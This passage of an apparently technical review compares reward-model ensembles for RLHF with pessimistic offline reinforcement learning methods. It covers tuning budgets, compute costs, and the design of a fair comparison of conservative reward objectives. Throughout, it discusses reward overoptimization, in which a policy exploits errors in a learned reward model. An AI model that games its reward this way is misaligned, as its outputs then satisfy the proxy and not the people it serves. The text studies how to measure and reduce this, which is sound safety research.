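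Measuring unfamiliarity by prediction error, as Yu, Wu and Block did for best-of-n, gave uneven results in these experiments. SAC-RND, which uses this measure, averaged 82.6 on locomotion, slightly more than ReBRAC. On the full set of 12 robot-hand datasets, it scored 12.9, compared with 49.9 for tuned TD3+BC.

### How much tuning the simple penalty needed

To tune ReBRAC, Tarasov and colleagues tried 20 combinations of its two weights on each locomotion and hand dataset, with four seeds per combination, or 80 training runs per dataset. They then trained the best combination with ten new seeds. The best weight for the policy's penalty varied a hundredfold between datasets for the same hopping robot, from 0.001 for random data to 0.1 for expert data. A β taken from another RLHF project could be just as far off.

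They also estimated how the result depends on the tuning budget. The table gives the expected locomotion score of the best policy found by testing a given number of randomly chosen settings in the simulator. IQL, another method without an ensemble, learns only from actions in the data.

| Settings tested | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
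| 5 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 74.8 |
| 20 | – | 74.0 | 76.0 |

IQL is the best choice with a single try, while ReBRAC is better with two or more. Nobody seems to have published such a table for reward model ensembles, although it would show whether a second hyperparameter is worth tuning. UWO might do better than a single reward model after twenty tries and worse after three. Or it might be the safer choice when there is time for only one run, because it works with a wide range of λ values.

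### Differences between Q-functions and reward models

Ensembles are less attractive for language models than for offline reinforcement learning, partly because the networks are much larger. Q-networks for simulated robots are so small that An and colleagues could train 500 of them on a single graphics card. A thousand training steps took 44 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the usual two networks, and memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes. Five hundred reward models with billions of parameters each would be infeasible for most projects, so an RLHF ensemble can have only a few members.

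The members of a reward model ensemble are also more alike, because they normally start from the same pretrained model, whereas Q-networks usually start from separate random weights. Five-member reward ensembles are thus smaller and less diverse than the ensembles that did best on D4RL. Pretraining the members separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, makes them more diverse, but few users could afford this for large models.

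A KL penalty is easier to apply to language models than a behavior penalty is to robots. The policy that collected a robot's data is often unknown, and TD3+BC can compare the new action only with the one recorded in the data. In RLHF, π_ref is available and gives an exact probability for every response. However, π_ref may not resemble the policies that produced the preference data, so staying close to it does not guarantee that the reward model is accurate.

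Reward models also need less pessimism than Q-functions because their errors do not feed back into their training. A Q-function learns partly from its own estimates of later states, so an error in one state spreads to earlier ones. A reward model learns directly from comparisons and then scores complete responses. It therefore avoids the problem that Ghasemipour and colleagues found with shared targets. Yan and colleagues' five heads come closest to having that problem, since they all learn from the probabilities of one earlier reward model.

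Offline reinforcement learning is meant for cases such as medical treatment, where trying a bad policy could cause harm. With a language model, however, people can judge sampled responses before any user sees them. Developers can then use those judgments to tune β and collect new comparisons where the reward model fails. These comparisons also correct errors that every ensemble member shares.

### A fair test

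A fair comparison needs at least the five kinds of reward in the table, each with the same number of training runs and human judgments.

| Reward | Settings to tune | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | β | Tuned KL baseline |
| Mean of five | β | Measures the effect of averaging |
| Lowest of five (WCO) | β | Measures conservatism without an added weight |
| Mean minus λ times variance (UWO) | β and λ | Measures conservatism with an added weight |
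| One reward model five times as large | β | Spends the same scoring compute on size |

With 20 runs for each reward, UWO could use five values of β and four of λ, while the others could use ten values of β with two seeds each. In Eisenstein and colleagues' sweep, the ensemble's best β was often at the edge of the range, so the range should extend far enough in both directions that no method's best value is at the edge.

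The larger reward model matters because it might beat the ensemble, as a single larger model beat Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest ensembles. Using an ensemble avoids pretraining a larger model only when no suitable one exists, and developers of open models often release several sizes.

Reporting only the best score for each reward would hide how the methods differ. Each policy should train until its reward and KL settle, and a curve should show judged quality against KL, with the same KL estimator used throughout. If WCO or UWO does no more than a stronger KL penalty would, its curve will coincide with the curve for the ensemble mean. A second plot, modeled on Tarasov and colleagues' table, should show the expected best quality after one, two, five and twenty tries.

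The judge must not share the reward models' errors, so people are the safest choice. A language model can judge most of the responses if it has a different pretrained base than the reward models and was not trained on the same preference data, but people should check a sample of its verdicts, especially on long responses and lists. The final comparison should use prompts held out from tuning.

It should also use new seeds for the reward models as well as for PPO. A single set of five reward models is only one of the many ensembles the same recipe could produce, and Coste and colleagues had only one ensemble of each size and noise level. Five fresh ensembles, each with its own PPO run, would show how much the results depend on chance.

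At Zhang and colleagues' speed, the 100 tuning runs and 25 final runs would take about 250 days on one machine with eight GPUs, or a little over a week on 30 machines. Training the reward models and scoring with the larger ones would add to this. The test is expensive for a university group but not for a large AI company.

### Evidence at larger scale

The published experiments used much smaller models than large companies deploy. Zhang and colleagues leave experiments on models of about 70 billion parameters to future work. None of these studies shows whether ensembles become more or less useful as the reward model grows. Better reward models leave fewer errors for an ensemble to catch, but a stronger policy may be better at finding those that remain.

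The experiments also kept the reward model fixed throughout training. Some RLHF pipelines periodically retrain it on comparisons of the current policy's responses, and Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would help as much there. Retraining adds data where the policy has moved, so it should shrink the errors that an ensemble is meant to detect. Disagreement between members could still help choose which responses people compare next, but Gleave and Irving found low correlations between disagreement and error, which suggests that this benefit may be small too.

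Dropping the KL penalty would simplify tuning, but the experiments with learned rewards give little support for it. Without the penalty, WCO and UWO still overoptimized somewhat in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs. SAC-N worked without an explicit behavior penalty on locomotion tasks, but it needed up to 500 networks.
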